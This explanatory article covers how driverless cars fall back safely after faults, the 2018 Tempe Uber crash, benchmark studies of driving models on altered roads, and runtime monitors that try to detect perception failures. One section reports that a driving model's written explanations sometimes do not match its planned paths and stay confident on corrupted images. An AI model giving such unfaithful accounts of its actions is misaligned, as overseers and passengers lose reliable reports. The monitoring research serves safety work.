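# How driverless cars and other complex AI systems fail safely, and how the safety response can cause a second accident

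## What does it mean for a driverless car to fail safely?

A driverless car is a road vehicle that computers steer, accelerate and brake with nobody at the controls. The most familiar kind is the robotaxi, which carries paying passengers. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* cites an International Energy Agency report that private fleets in China and the United States more than doubled in 2025, to 8,000 vehicles. Such a car will eventually meet a situation in which it cannot go on driving normally, such as a burst tyre, mud on a sensor, or snowfall when its makers built it for clear roads. What the system or a person then does is called the *fallback*, and it can determine whether a burst tyre causes a delay or an injury.

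A train is the classic example of a machine that fails safely. On a typical train, air pressure in a pipe along its length holds the brakes off. If a hose bursts or a coupling comes apart, the pressure drops, the brakes go on and the train stops. Signals keep other trains off its stretch of track, so it can wait there for an hour with little danger to anyone.

A car's brakes can be as dependable as a train's, but railway signals keep other trains away from a stopped train, and nothing similar protects a car that stops in traffic. The next driver may be two seconds behind and looking at a phone, so a sudden stop risks a rear-end collision. Pulling over reduces that risk, but the car has to find an acceptable place to stop and get there. That means driving for several more seconds, perhaps past cyclists and pedestrians, with equipment that has just proved unreliable.

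### Who drives, and who takes over

An *automated driving system* (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human driver, within stated conditions. It works in four stages. First, perception software uses signals from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) to list nearby objects with their positions and speeds, such as a parked van, a cyclist or a pedestrian at the kerb. Prediction software then estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. A planner picks a path and speed that keep clear of those positions, and a controller converts the plan into steering angle, braking and motor torque. The cycle repeats many times a second. An error in one stage can cause errors in later ones. If perception misses the pedestrian, the planner treats the space they occupy as empty road and may plan a path through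 it.

Some developers train a single neural network to handle most of the steps between sensor signals and driving commands. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) point out in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* that such a network still has to contain the same abilities in some implicit form.

*Driver assistance* also steers and brakes, and it can look much the same to a passenger, but a human driver must supervise the system and remains responsible throughout. The European text on such systems published by EUR-Lex describes them as supporting a driver without replacing one, and allows only an ADS to let the driver disengage from the driving task. The fallback in a car with driver assistance is therefore the human driver, even when that person isn't paying attention.

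SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts these systems into levels from 0 to 5 in a document called J3016. The most important distinction for failing safely is between Level 3 and Level 4. Both levels cover automated driving under defined conditions, but they differ in who or what must respond when something goes wrong. According to the short descriptions in the September 2026 revision (SAE, 2026), Level 3 still needs human driving "following an alert or evident vehicle malfunction", while Level 4 needs no human driving "to mitigate risk". A robotaxi with an empty driver's seat has to meet the Level 4 description because nobody on board can take over.

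### Where the car may drive, and how it stops

The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is designed to drive. One robotaxi's ODD might be the mapped streets of a single city, below a certain speed, by day or night but never in snow. A car can leave its ODD while still inside its mapped area. In the case that Brettin and colleagues work through, the car meets a construction site in the middle of an ordinary route, and the automated driving system cannot drive through it by itself. A change in the weather can also put a car outside its ODD, even if the car is standing still.

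When the trip cannot continue, the car performs a *minimal risk manoeuvre* (MRM), the driving actions that bring it to a stop. The manoeuvre is meant to leave the car in a stable, stopped state called the *minimal risk condition* (MRC). BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary of automated driving, lists the usual causes: mechanical breakdown, ADS failure, departure from the ODD, or a human driver who does not respond to a request to take over.

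The best MRC depends on the road, the traffic and what still works on the car. The same entry gives two examples. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault may move to the hard shoulder, slow gently to a stop and switch on its hazard lights. Moving over and slowing down are the MRM, and being stopped on the shoulder with the hazard lights on is the MRC. A slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might do better to stop at once, wherever it is. Proposed guidance on new United Nations rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, allows a similar range of end states, from a stop in lane to the nearest parking spot.

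### Three ways to cope with a fault

Stopping is only one response to a fault. Engineers describe the alternatives with "fail-" words, which for years they used loosely. In a literature review for *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) found, for example, that some writers used "fail-operational" to mean full continued service, while others meant only enough service to reach a stop. They based their own definitions on four criteria: whether the system has a fault (an abnormal condition that can cause a part to fail), whether it can remain in a *safe state* (one in which it poses no unreasonable risk), whether it still does its job, and whether it does that job as well as a fault-free system should.

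For each combination of faults *f*, the taxonomy combines the answers to the middle two questions into a single number, *o(f)*. It is 1 if the system is in a safe state and still doing its job, 0 if it is in a safe state but has stopped doing its job, and −1 if it is not in a safe state. The last question is how the performance still available, *pₐ(f)*, compares with the nominal performance, *pₙₒₘ*.

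| Term | Condition | What it means | Car example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | *o(f)* = 1 and *pₐ(f)* ≥ *pₙₒₘ* | The system keeps performing its full function | One of two steering motors fails, and the other supplies all the torque the car needs |
| Fail-degraded | *o(f)* = 1 and *pₐ(f)* < *pₙₒₘ* | The system keeps working with reduced performance | An engine in "limp-home" mode lets the trip continue at lower speed |
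| Fail-safe | *o(f)* = 0 | The system ceases its function and moves to a defined state that remains safe | An ADS that can no longer complete any trip brings the car to rest where its risk is acceptable |
| Fail-unsafe | *o(f)* = −1 | The system cannot maintain a safe state | A car loses all steering at speed |

In the steering example, the right term depends on which part of the car it describes. A steer-by-wire car controls the steering angle electronically, here through two motors, A and B, that both push on the steering rack. Suppose motor A develops a fault and a built-in mechanism cuts its torque to zero. Motor A is fail-safe because it has stopped working in a defined and harmless way. The steering system as a whole is fail-operational if motor B alone can deliver the full torque that the specification requires. It is fail-degraded if motor B can deliver less than that but still enough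 to drive safely, and fail-unsafe if motor B can't deliver enough for safe driving, even though motor A behaved as designed.

The term "fail-operational" therefore describes a whole car poorly unless the speaker also names the faults. Stolte and colleagues tie each term to a specific combination of faults, and note that a single combination the designers didn't plan for is enough to make the term wrong for the whole system. Judging whether a part responds safely also requires looking beyond that part. A steering motor that goes limp is harmless because a second motor works beside it. Similarly, when a car pulls over, other road users may have to adapt, and whether its new position is safe depends partly on whether they can.

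To stop safely, a car also needs some parts to keep working when others fail. Stolte and colleagues illustrate this with Safe Halt, an emergency-stop system from a German research project. While the car drives normally, its main software keeps preparing an emergency path to a stopping place, with a maximum speed for each point. If the main software fails, Safe Halt follows the last path it received. A separate perception system monitors that path for obstacles so that the car can slow down for anything that has moved into the way. A selector switches from the normal plan to the emergency one, and it has to be fail-operational because a fault in it could prevent the car from using the emergency plan.

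### Why a minimal risk condition may not be safe

Considerable risk can remain when a car reaches a "minimal risk condition" (MRC). In January 2020 BSI defined the MRC as a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised", but since June of that year its definition has referred only to reducing risk. Reducing risk means making it lower than it would be if the car carried on driving. A car that stops in the middle lane of a motorway at night may be safer than it was driving blind, but still be in serious danger.

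A state is safe only if its risk is below an absolute threshold, the level that society accepts. Stolte and colleagues conclude that the risk in a minimal risk condition (MRC) may exceed that threshold, so an MRC is not necessarily a safe state. Of the standards documents they compared, the 2021 draft of ISO 21448 treated "MRC" and "safe state" as equivalent, while the technical report ISO/TR 4804 distinguished them. In their own example of an automated car, Stolte and colleagues had to assume that the MRC was a safe state, and they left proving this for any particular operational design domain (ODD) to further research.

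Drafting papers at the United Nations now use a more modest term, "mitigated risk condition", which doesn't imply that the remaining risk is small. Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* describes the rules for ADS that a UN forum adopted on 24 June 2026. One version is a regulation under a 1958 treaty, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months of 30 July, according to the notice from the United Nations (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139 (GTR)* records a proposal to replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "mitigated risk condition" in part of the text.

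Bryant Walker Smith shows the practical side of this dispute over words in an essay for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022), which asks whether a stop in an active traffic lane can count as an MRC. In one case, the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic and the car cannot reach the shoulder. In another, a blizzard makes a narrow road impassable. In both cases, stopping in the lane is the best that any driver could do. In the third, the car hits a deer and loses critical sensors. It could still roll to the shoulder, but the ADS can no longer tell whether the way is clear. Stopping in the lane may again be the best available choice, but the ADS has failed, because a working ADS in the same car on the same road would have reached the shoulder.

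Smith proposes to separate the condition that a damaged ADS can *attain* from the condition that one should *expect* of a working one. He argues that Level 4 loses its meaning without some such minimum. If the MRC is whatever state a system manages to reach, then every system that can stop the car always reaches it, and a car that merely brakes in its lane when its driver fails to respond would qualify as Level 4. He concedes that someone has to draw the line between the ADS and the rest of the car, and that it is unclear on which side a brake actuator falls. This makes the definition hard to write, but it does little to weaken the point about the deer, that a stop can be the right choice at that moment and still count against the design.

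### When nothing has broken

The international standard ISO 26262, on *functional safety*, covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a loose cable or a memory chip that corrupts a number. But a car can also behave dangerously when every part works, for example when a camera faces a low sun and records only glare, or when a perception network trained on pictures of upright lorries does not recognise one lying on its side. Engineers call these limits of the design *functional insufficiencies*. A different standard, ISO 21448, on the *safety of the intended functionality*, covers them, including incomplete specifications and technical limits that the designers did not take into account.

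The two kinds of trouble need different remedies. A second camera of the same type helps if the first has a loose cable, but not if the sun blinds both. The "fail-" terms also do not fit cases like glare well, because Stolte and colleagues define them on the assumption that the specification is sufficient and that the designers have allowed for every technical limit. An undamaged car that mistakes an overturned lorry for open road may detect no fault, and then nothing triggers its fallback.

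### Secondary accidents

A *secondary accident* is harm caused either by the response to a first failure or crash, or by the vehicle left stopped afterward.

The manoeuvre itself can cause harm. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over after a collision. Simply braking can also be unsafe. Brettin and colleagues describe earlier work in which several of the same researchers simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the following driver reacted, and judged the strategy unsafe under their assumptions. Brettin and colleagues would not call a stop a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) if the car makes it without analysing its surroundings.

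In other cases, the manoeuvre goes smoothly but the stopped vehicle causes harm later, when another driver runs into it or it blocks an ambulance. Checking only whether the car reached its MRC would miss harm both during and after the manoeuvre. SAE's *Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* (2026), an April comment on the draft UN rules, noted that the draft required no report when a car reached its MRC in an unsafe place or when conflicts occurred during the MRC.

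Traffic engineers use the similar phrase *secondary crash* more narrowly, for a crash that results from an earlier one, as when a driver hits the line of cars stopped behind a collision. A secondary accident can also follow a failure that isn't a crash, such as a van rear-ending a robotaxi that stopped in its lane because a sensor failed.

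## Why can a more accurate and more complex model fail in new ways?

A new version of a car's driving software can make fewer errors than the old one and still do more harm, because accuracy measures how often errors happen, not how serious they are. Suppose the old version, model A, makes 100 errors per million decisions, most of them minor, such as braking needlessly, with an average harm of 1 unit. The new version, model B, makes only 10 errors per million, but they include failures to brake for a person, and their average harm is 20. Model A then does 100 × 1 = 100 units of harm per million decisions, while model B does 10 × 20 = 200, twice as much.

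These numbers are only an illustration. If model B avoided nine in ten of model A's errors at random, the average harm would stay at 1 and the total would fall to 10. Model B does more total harm only if its average error is more than ten times as harmful as model A's. That can happen because developers tend to fix common mistakes first, since every test drive supplies more examples of them. The remaining errors then cluster in rare situations, like the overturned lorry, some of which are very dangerous.

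Rare errors are also hard to measure. A test of 100,000 decisions would find about ten errors by model A and about one by model B, and one error is too few to estimate the average harm of model B's errors.

### What an average can hide

Some of the newest driving software consists of *vision-language-action* models, large neural networks that take in camera images and produce both a driving path and a sentence explaining it. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists robustness in rare situations among these models' unsolved problems. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested one such model, Alpamayo R1, on 1,996 recorded driving scenes. They ran each scene unaltered and then with eight kinds of simulated sensor trouble: darkness, glare, light fog, heavy fog and four levels of image noise. The model predicted the car's path over the next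 6.4 seconds as 64 points, and they measured how far those points lay from the correct path.

The average error rose from 2.00 metres on clean images to only 2.30 metres under the heaviest noise. But when Priyadershi and Frtunikj compared each noisy path with the clean path for the same scene, 70.6% of the paths had shifted by more than "5 m". The average can change little even when most paths shift, because paths that move closer to the correct one offset paths that move further away. Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe the 5 m shift as enough to carry a car across several lanes at highway speed, but their formula doesn't support that. It takes the square root of the sum of the squared shifts at all 64 points, so a steady shift of about 0.6 metres at every point already reaches 5. The noise therefore changed most of the paths noticeably, but the figure doesn't show that most cars would have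 left their lane.

An average also mixes easy situations with critical ones. The model was most accurate when following another vehicle, with an error of 1.75 metres without noise, but heavy noise increased that error by 0.34 metres, one of the largest increases in the study. The increase was about as large in scenes with stop signals. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that the model relies heavily on seeing the vehicle ahead, which helps until the image degrades. The test was *open-loop*, meaning that the model's output never moved a car, so they could not count crashes and one bad path could not lead to a worse one.

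### Confident mistakes

A driverless car can slow down when its perception software is uncertain, but this safeguard doesn't help when the software is confidently wrong. Suppose that a car slows down whenever its perception model estimates more than a 5% chance of an obstacle ahead. An older model can't identify an overturned lorry and estimates a 30% chance of an obstacle, but the 30% estimate still makes the car slow down. A newer model is better at recognising open road, but it mistakes the lorry's pale roof for road and estimates a 1% chance, so the car continues at full speed.

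Priyadershi and Frtunikj found that Alpamayo R1's explanations used phrases such as "since the lane ahead is clear" with the same confidence whether the images were clean or corrupted. In one scene, the explanation changed from keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead to staying in lane because nothing needed attention. Nothing in the new explanation would have alerted a planner or a passenger that it no longer mentioned the vehicle.

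### Accidents in which nothing breaks

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that systems with two properties will produce serious accidents however carefully people run them. *Interactive complexity* means the parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. *Tight coupling* means each step follows the last so quickly or rigidly that people have little time or slack to intervene. In a system with both, small failures eventually combine into a large one. Safety devices may not prevent this, because each one adds a part that can interact with the others.

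Driving is a good example of tight coupling. At 44 mph a car covers about 20 metres every second, and prediction and planning use the output of perception almost at once. But a car can loosen the coupling by slowing down, which gives every later stage more time.

Interactive complexity fits neural networks less closely. Perrow had in mind separate parts, such as valves, pumps and alarms, that fail in unlucky combinations. A neural network produces each output from millions or billions of numerical weights acting together, and it can make an error without any one of them failing. Perrow's theory also predicts that accidents will happen but not how often, so we can't use it to tell which of two cars is more dangerous. Researchers at Berkeley later pointed out that aircraft carriers and air traffic control are complex and tightly coupled, yet avoid catastrophe most of the time.

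The engineer Nancy Leveson makes a related argument in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She argues that safety depends on how parts work together, so an accident can happen even when every part does what its specification requires. One of her examples is a computer that controlled a chemical reactor. Its programmers were told that, after any fault in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave every control as it was, which seemed a safe response. One day a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox, and the computer froze the controls. Catalyst had just been added to the reactor, and the flow of cooling water had only begun to rise. Because the controls were frozen, the flow couldn't rise further, and the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air.

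Leveson's argument needs some adjustment for a learned model, because nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like. Developers instead supply examples and a score to improve, so it is often unclear whether the model "worked as specified". The argument applies most directly where engineers' hand-written rules use a learned model's output.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental automated driving system (ADS), and an operator in the driver's seat was supposed to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the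 ADS logged no sensor or system failure during the trip, and the car's radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the ADS classified her as | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No prediction; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (unknown object) | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
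| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Nowhere, or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Nowhere; partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane; emergency begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; alarm sounds |

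The woman was walking across the road the whole time, but the ADS never predicted that she would cross it. To tell which way something is moving, software needs its position at two or more moments. Uber's ADS discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its classification changed, so each time the woman's label changed, it treated her as something that had just appeared. It then predicted either that she would stay still or that she would move as objects with her new label usually do, which for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane meant travelling along the lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

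At 1.5 seconds before impact, the ADS planned to steer around what it took for a stationary object. By 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked, and avoiding the pedestrian required harder braking than Uber allowed the ADS to use. A rule that Uber called *action suppression* then delayed braking for one second to give the ADS time to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator time to take over. The ADS did not alert the operator at the start of that second, during which the car travelled about 19 metres.

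Uber added the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent and needless manoeuvres. The fear had some basis, because in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars while they were driving themselves, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. That count doesn't show how many of the 25 followed unnecessary braking.

After the delay, if the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, the ADS was programmed to sound an alarm and begin slowing gently, without braking hard to reduce the impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

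Removing the one-second delay, which attracted much attention, would probably not have prevented the crash. Uber also limited the rate at which braking could increase to 5 m/s² per second. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking within that limit from the start of the emergency would have reduced the impact speed only to between 30 and 35 mph. The ADS had lost more time in the preceding 4.4 seconds, when it kept relabelling the pedestrian and discarding the evidence that she was crossing.

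The Volvo's own emergency braking might have done better. It was inactive because Volvo and Uber considered it incompatible with Uber's system. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake unit had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's walk across the road with its own system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

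This supports Leveson's argument better than Perrow's. The unstable labels were a functional insufficiency, which is a limit of the design rather than a broken part. The car then failed to brake because of how hand-written rules handled those labels, and most of the rules worked as Uber had designed them.

The crash is weaker evidence about the dangers of learned models in general, because different rules could have used the same labels more safely. The operator was also streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact.

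### Equal scores, different behaviour

Even without rules around it, a model may behave in ways that its test score doesn't reveal. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many different models that do about equally well on the standard test. That test usually draws its examples from the same source as the training data, so it cannot distinguish between models that differ only in how they handle kinds of input that weren't in that data.

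They give a simple example from epidemics. In a standard model of an outbreak, infections at first grow at the rate β − 1/*D*, where β measures how fast infected people pass on the disease and *D* is how many days they stay infectious. Researchers can estimate this rate from early case counts, but not β and *D* separately. For example, β = 0.4 with *D* = 10 gives a growth rate of 0.3 per day, and so does β = 1.3 with *D* = 1. Both pairs fit the early data equally well, but the first predicts that about 40% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts about 3%. Which pair a computer finds when fitting the model to early data would depend on an arbitrary choice, such as the starting values for its search.

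Neural networks have far more adjustable numbers than simpler models, so there are more ways for two networks to perform equally well on a test but differently on other inputs. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier on the same pictures, changing only the *random seed*, which determines details such as the starting weights. On the standard test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's score on the standard test was a poor predictor of its score on the corrupted pictures.

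Accuracy here fell by 56 points, while the 50 copies differed from one another by only a few, so most of the drop was common to all of them. Underspecification also made a bad result less predictable. D'Amour and colleagues tested no driving models, but the same risk applies to driving. A developer might retrain a car's perception software, get the same score as before, and release a version that handles snow differently from the one that passed last winter's tests.

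### Driving models on altered roads

In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) looked for such hidden differences in seven recent driving models. They tested the models in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The tests were *closed-loop*, meaning that each model controlled the simulated car and had to deal with the results. They built 100 pairs of short routes. One route in each pair contained a standard CARLA situation, and the other kept the same place and traffic but changed one thing, for example by replacing a pedestrian with an animal or blocking the whole road instead of part of it. On the altered routes, the models' success rates fell by an average of 22.8% relative to the familiar ones. The four strongest models did as follows.

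| Model | Success on familiar routes | Success on altered routes |
|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% |

A buyer who chose the top scorer on the familiar routes would pick PlanT 2.0, which came second on the altered ones. HiP-AD was last of the four on the familiar routes but overtook SimLingo on the altered ones. Better sensors would not have prevented PlanT 2.0's decline, because it uses no cameras or lidar and gets the exact position of every object from the simulator. Near roadworks, it had learned to change lanes in response to traffic cones. When the researchers removed the cones but left the large warning sign in the road, PlanT 2.0's combined score for driving quality and success fell from 100 to 0.

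In another failure, TransFuser++ detected a vehicle blocking the road but still planned to drive at full speed. SimLingo, which uses one camera and can describe its actions in words, was tested with a group of pedestrians walking along its lane. It often described a car or cyclist that wasn't there, and it collided in 87% of these runs. In another test, a wall stood across the road, usually with a photograph of a road printed on it. All four models fell from a combined score of around 100 to 0.

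When a road is blocked, the right fallback is often to stop and wait, but Gerstenecker and colleagues found that the models tended to keep following the lane.

The models applied some of what they had learned to new situations. When they had to slow down for something unfamiliar ahead, the combined score of the four strongest fell by only 7.2% on average. They were also good at ignoring objects beside the road. CARLA has a limited set of objects and situations, which makes shortcuts easy to learn, and its images are only roughly realistic. The size of the drop may therefore be quite different for a commercial robotaxi.

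### When complexity makes a car safer

Gerstenecker and colleagues also tested a driver made of hand-written rules, and its success rate fell only slightly, from 97.0% on familiar routes to 95.3% on altered ones. This doesn't show that simpler software is safer, because the driver received perfect information from the simulator and the researchers had extended it specifically to handle the new situations. The result shows that the routes were solvable, but not how a rule-based car would cope with a situation its programmers had not foreseen.

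Simple systems also miss hazards. Priyadershi and Frtunikj compared Alpamayo R1 with a simple predictor that assumes the car will keep going straight at its current speed. The simple predictor was off by 6.32 metres on average, while Alpamayo R1 was off by 2.30 metres on average even under the heaviest noise. Alpamayo R1's written explanations also seemed to help. Its average error was lower in all nine conditions when it produced them than when the researchers prevented it from doing so. The reduction was 11.8% on average and largest in lane changes. However, preventing the explanations also changed how much text the model could generate, so the reasoning itself may not account for all of the improvement.

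D'Amour and colleagues' image tests support the same conclusion. A larger classifier, trained on far more images, scored 55.5% on the pixelated images, while the smaller one averaged 19.7%. The scores of the larger classifier's copies still varied more on corrupted images than on clean ones, but almost any of those copies would have been a better choice than the smaller classifier.

After the Tempe crash, Uber also added functions to the ADS so that it would keep an object's tracking history when its label changed, and brake hard even when braking could only reduce the force of a collision. Fortune (2019) reported Uber's claim that the revised software would have identified the woman correctly and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before impact. This is weak evidence of how the software would handle an unfamiliar case, because Uber was assessing its own software on a crash it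 had already studied. Still, keeping the tracking history could plausibly have helped, because the woman's earlier positions would have shown that she was crossing.

Uber also made Volvo's emergency braking available while the ADS was driving. This gave the car a second system that could brake for a person the ADS had misjudged, but it also added one more interaction to manage. Such a backup removes more danger than it adds only if it doesn't tend to fail at the same moments as the system it backs up.

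## How can the car tell that it is failing?

A car can fall back only after something on board has detected the problem. A *runtime monitor* is software that watches a system while it operates and raises an alarm when something seems wrong. It can miss a real failure and let the car drive on, or raise a false alarm and make the car stop unnecessarily. Making it more sensitive reduces the misses but usually adds false alarms.

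### Broken parts, conflicting sensors and impossible readings

Hardware self-tests are good at detecting parts that have stopped working, such as a crashed computer, a loose cable or a dead sensor. A *watchdog timer*, for example, restarts the main computer or switches to a spare if the computer stops sending a regular signal. Memory chips store a few check digits alongside each number, and the digits no longer match if a fault changes the number. Self-tests can't detect a functional insufficiency, because every part still passes. Uber's car in Tempe, for example, logged no failure while it was misjudging the pedestrian.

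Comparing sensors can catch some of the errors that self-tests miss. If the lidar reports a solid object 40 metres ahead and the camera software reports clear road, at least one is wrong. With only two sources the car can't tell which, so it has to act on the more dangerous reading or check a third source. The comparison also misses any error that both sources share, and it raises false alarms when sensors disagree for harmless reasons, such as a lidar beam reflecting off exhaust steam. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) applies the idea to perception software. One monitor flags disagreement between differently built models, and another flags unfamiliar scenes. Both worked in initial trials, but the evaluation was qualitative and gives no error rates.

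Software can also check results against physics. A van cannot move 20 metres sideways in a tenth of a second, and if a car's wheels are turning at 30 mph, its satellite position should be changing. Such checks catch corrupted data and some tracking errors, such as when a pedestrian in the middle of an open road vanishes from the object list. They rarely reveal an object that perception never detected, because an empty road is physically possible.

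If a driving model explains its plans in words, the car can also check whether the planned path matches the explanation. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, studied 150 pairs of explanations and paths from Alpamayo 1.5, a model in the same family as the one in *Lost in Fog*. They judged 50 of the explanations unreliable, mostly because the camera images did not support them, and set those pairs aside. In the other 100 pairs, 26 paths did not match their explanation. Seven of those 26 were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched. A check that identified every mismatch correctly would have caught 7 of the 9 unsafe paths, but 19 of its 26 alarms would have been for safe paths. The researchers' automated checks were less accurate, and a car on the road has no person to remove the unreliable explanations first.

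### Uncertain models and unfamiliar scenes

Most perception networks attach a confidence score to each object they detect, and a low score can serve as a warning. But if a network misses a cyclist completely, there may be no score to check.

A *deep ensemble* gives a fuller measure of uncertainty. Developers train several copies of a network from different starting weights and run them all on the same input. If the outputs differ widely, the training data probably did not determine the answer. In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), ensembles caught most misbehaviour in a driving simulator without any false alarms. However, real roads are much more varied than a simulator, and copies trained on the same data can all give the same wrong answer with high confidence.

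*Out-of-distribution detection* looks for inputs unlike the training data. A simple version converts each image into a list of numbers that summarises its content, then measures how far that list is from those of the most similar training images. A large distance triggers the alarm. The method could flag a road covered in volcanic ash even if no engineer had anticipated it. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that filtering out unfamiliar images improved the performance of networks that label each part of a scene, which is some evidence that the method helps.

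However, an unfamiliar scene can be harmless, and a detector can miss a small or half-hidden person in an ordinary one. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested whether three out-of-distribution methods could predict when a standard object detector would miss someone in everyday photographs. They scored each method by its *AUROC*, the probability that it gives a higher alarm score to a randomly chosen failure than to a randomly chosen success. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect method would score 1. The three methods scored between 0.525 and 0.543.

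Zimmermann and colleagues did much better with a monitor that uses a second, general-purpose vision network and was trained on labelled examples of the detector's misses. It scored 0.929. They set it to reject 5% of the images in which the detector had missed nobody. The detector missed 15.5% of the people in the images the monitor accepted, compared with 35.7% of the people in all the images. In pictures with rain, snow or fog, the same setting reduced the share missed only from 33.9% to 28.6%, so the monitor helped much less than it did with ordinary photographs. These were general photographs rather than driving scenes, and running a second large network may take too long in a moving car.

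### Tests on recorded driving

Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, ran a similar comparison on real driving data. They used CenterPoint, a neural network that finds objects in lidar data, and 6,019 recorded moments, or *frames*, from 150 drives. A frame counted as a failure if CenterPoint missed at least one road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car, which happened in about 15% of frames. They compared three ways of detecting these failures: a measure of how unfamiliar each frame was, CenterPoint's own confidence, and monitors they had trained to recognise failures from the network's internal signals.

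| Monitor | AUROC | False alarms in sound frames when the monitor misses 5% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's confidence | 0.436 | 95.7% |
| Distance from familiar frames | 0.617 | 87.4% |
| Trained monitor, one frame | 0.686 | 81.8% |
| Trained monitor, four frames | 0.704 | 75.9% |

The network's confidence was worse than a coin toss at identifying the frames in which it failed. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that this is because crowded scenes contain more objects to miss but also more objects that the network detects with high confidence. They used only the highest confidence score in each frame, so the result is weak evidence about ensembles. The best monitor learned from four-frame sequences covering 1.5 seconds. When set to catch half of the failures, it raised false alarms in 24% of the frames without failures. When set to catch 99%, no version of the monitor was much better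 than an alarm that is always on.

Missing an object is not always dangerous, so these rates probably overstate the problem for a car that only needs to detect serious failures. They are still far too high for a car to stop at every alarm. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend using their monitor alongside other evidence.

*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) suggests that a monitor may not need access to a network's internal signals to detect its failures. The network tested draws a map of nearby lanes, and a frame counted as a failure if the average error of the matched lanes exceeded half a metre. A monitor trained only on the finished map scored an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.780 for one trained on the internal signals and at most 0.729 for a measure of unfamiliarity. Adding the internal signals to the finished map brought no clear improvement.

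Advani and colleagues found the same pattern for a planning network. A monitor using internal signals scored 0.868, while one using the car's own motion, its driving command and the planned path scored 0.924. Because the planned path also determines the error that the monitor has to predict, they repeated the test with other failures, such as coming too close to another road user, and again found no clear benefit from using internal signals. If this holds more widely, an outside company or regulator could build a useful monitor without access to the model's internals.

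### Two channels that fail together

Engineers often deal with an unreliable part by installing two of them. Suppose a car has two *channels*, each with its own sensors and computer, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any given hour. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 100 million.

Now suppose that 1% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both channels, such as a bug in software they share. A failure of this kind is called a *common-cause failure*, and its probability is 1/100 × 1/10,000, or 1 in a million per hour. The chance that both channels fail independently adds only about 1 in 100 million, so sharing 1% of failures makes the loss of both channels about 100 times more likely. In a fleet of 8,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day, a car would lose both channels about every 12 days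 instead of every 3.4 years.

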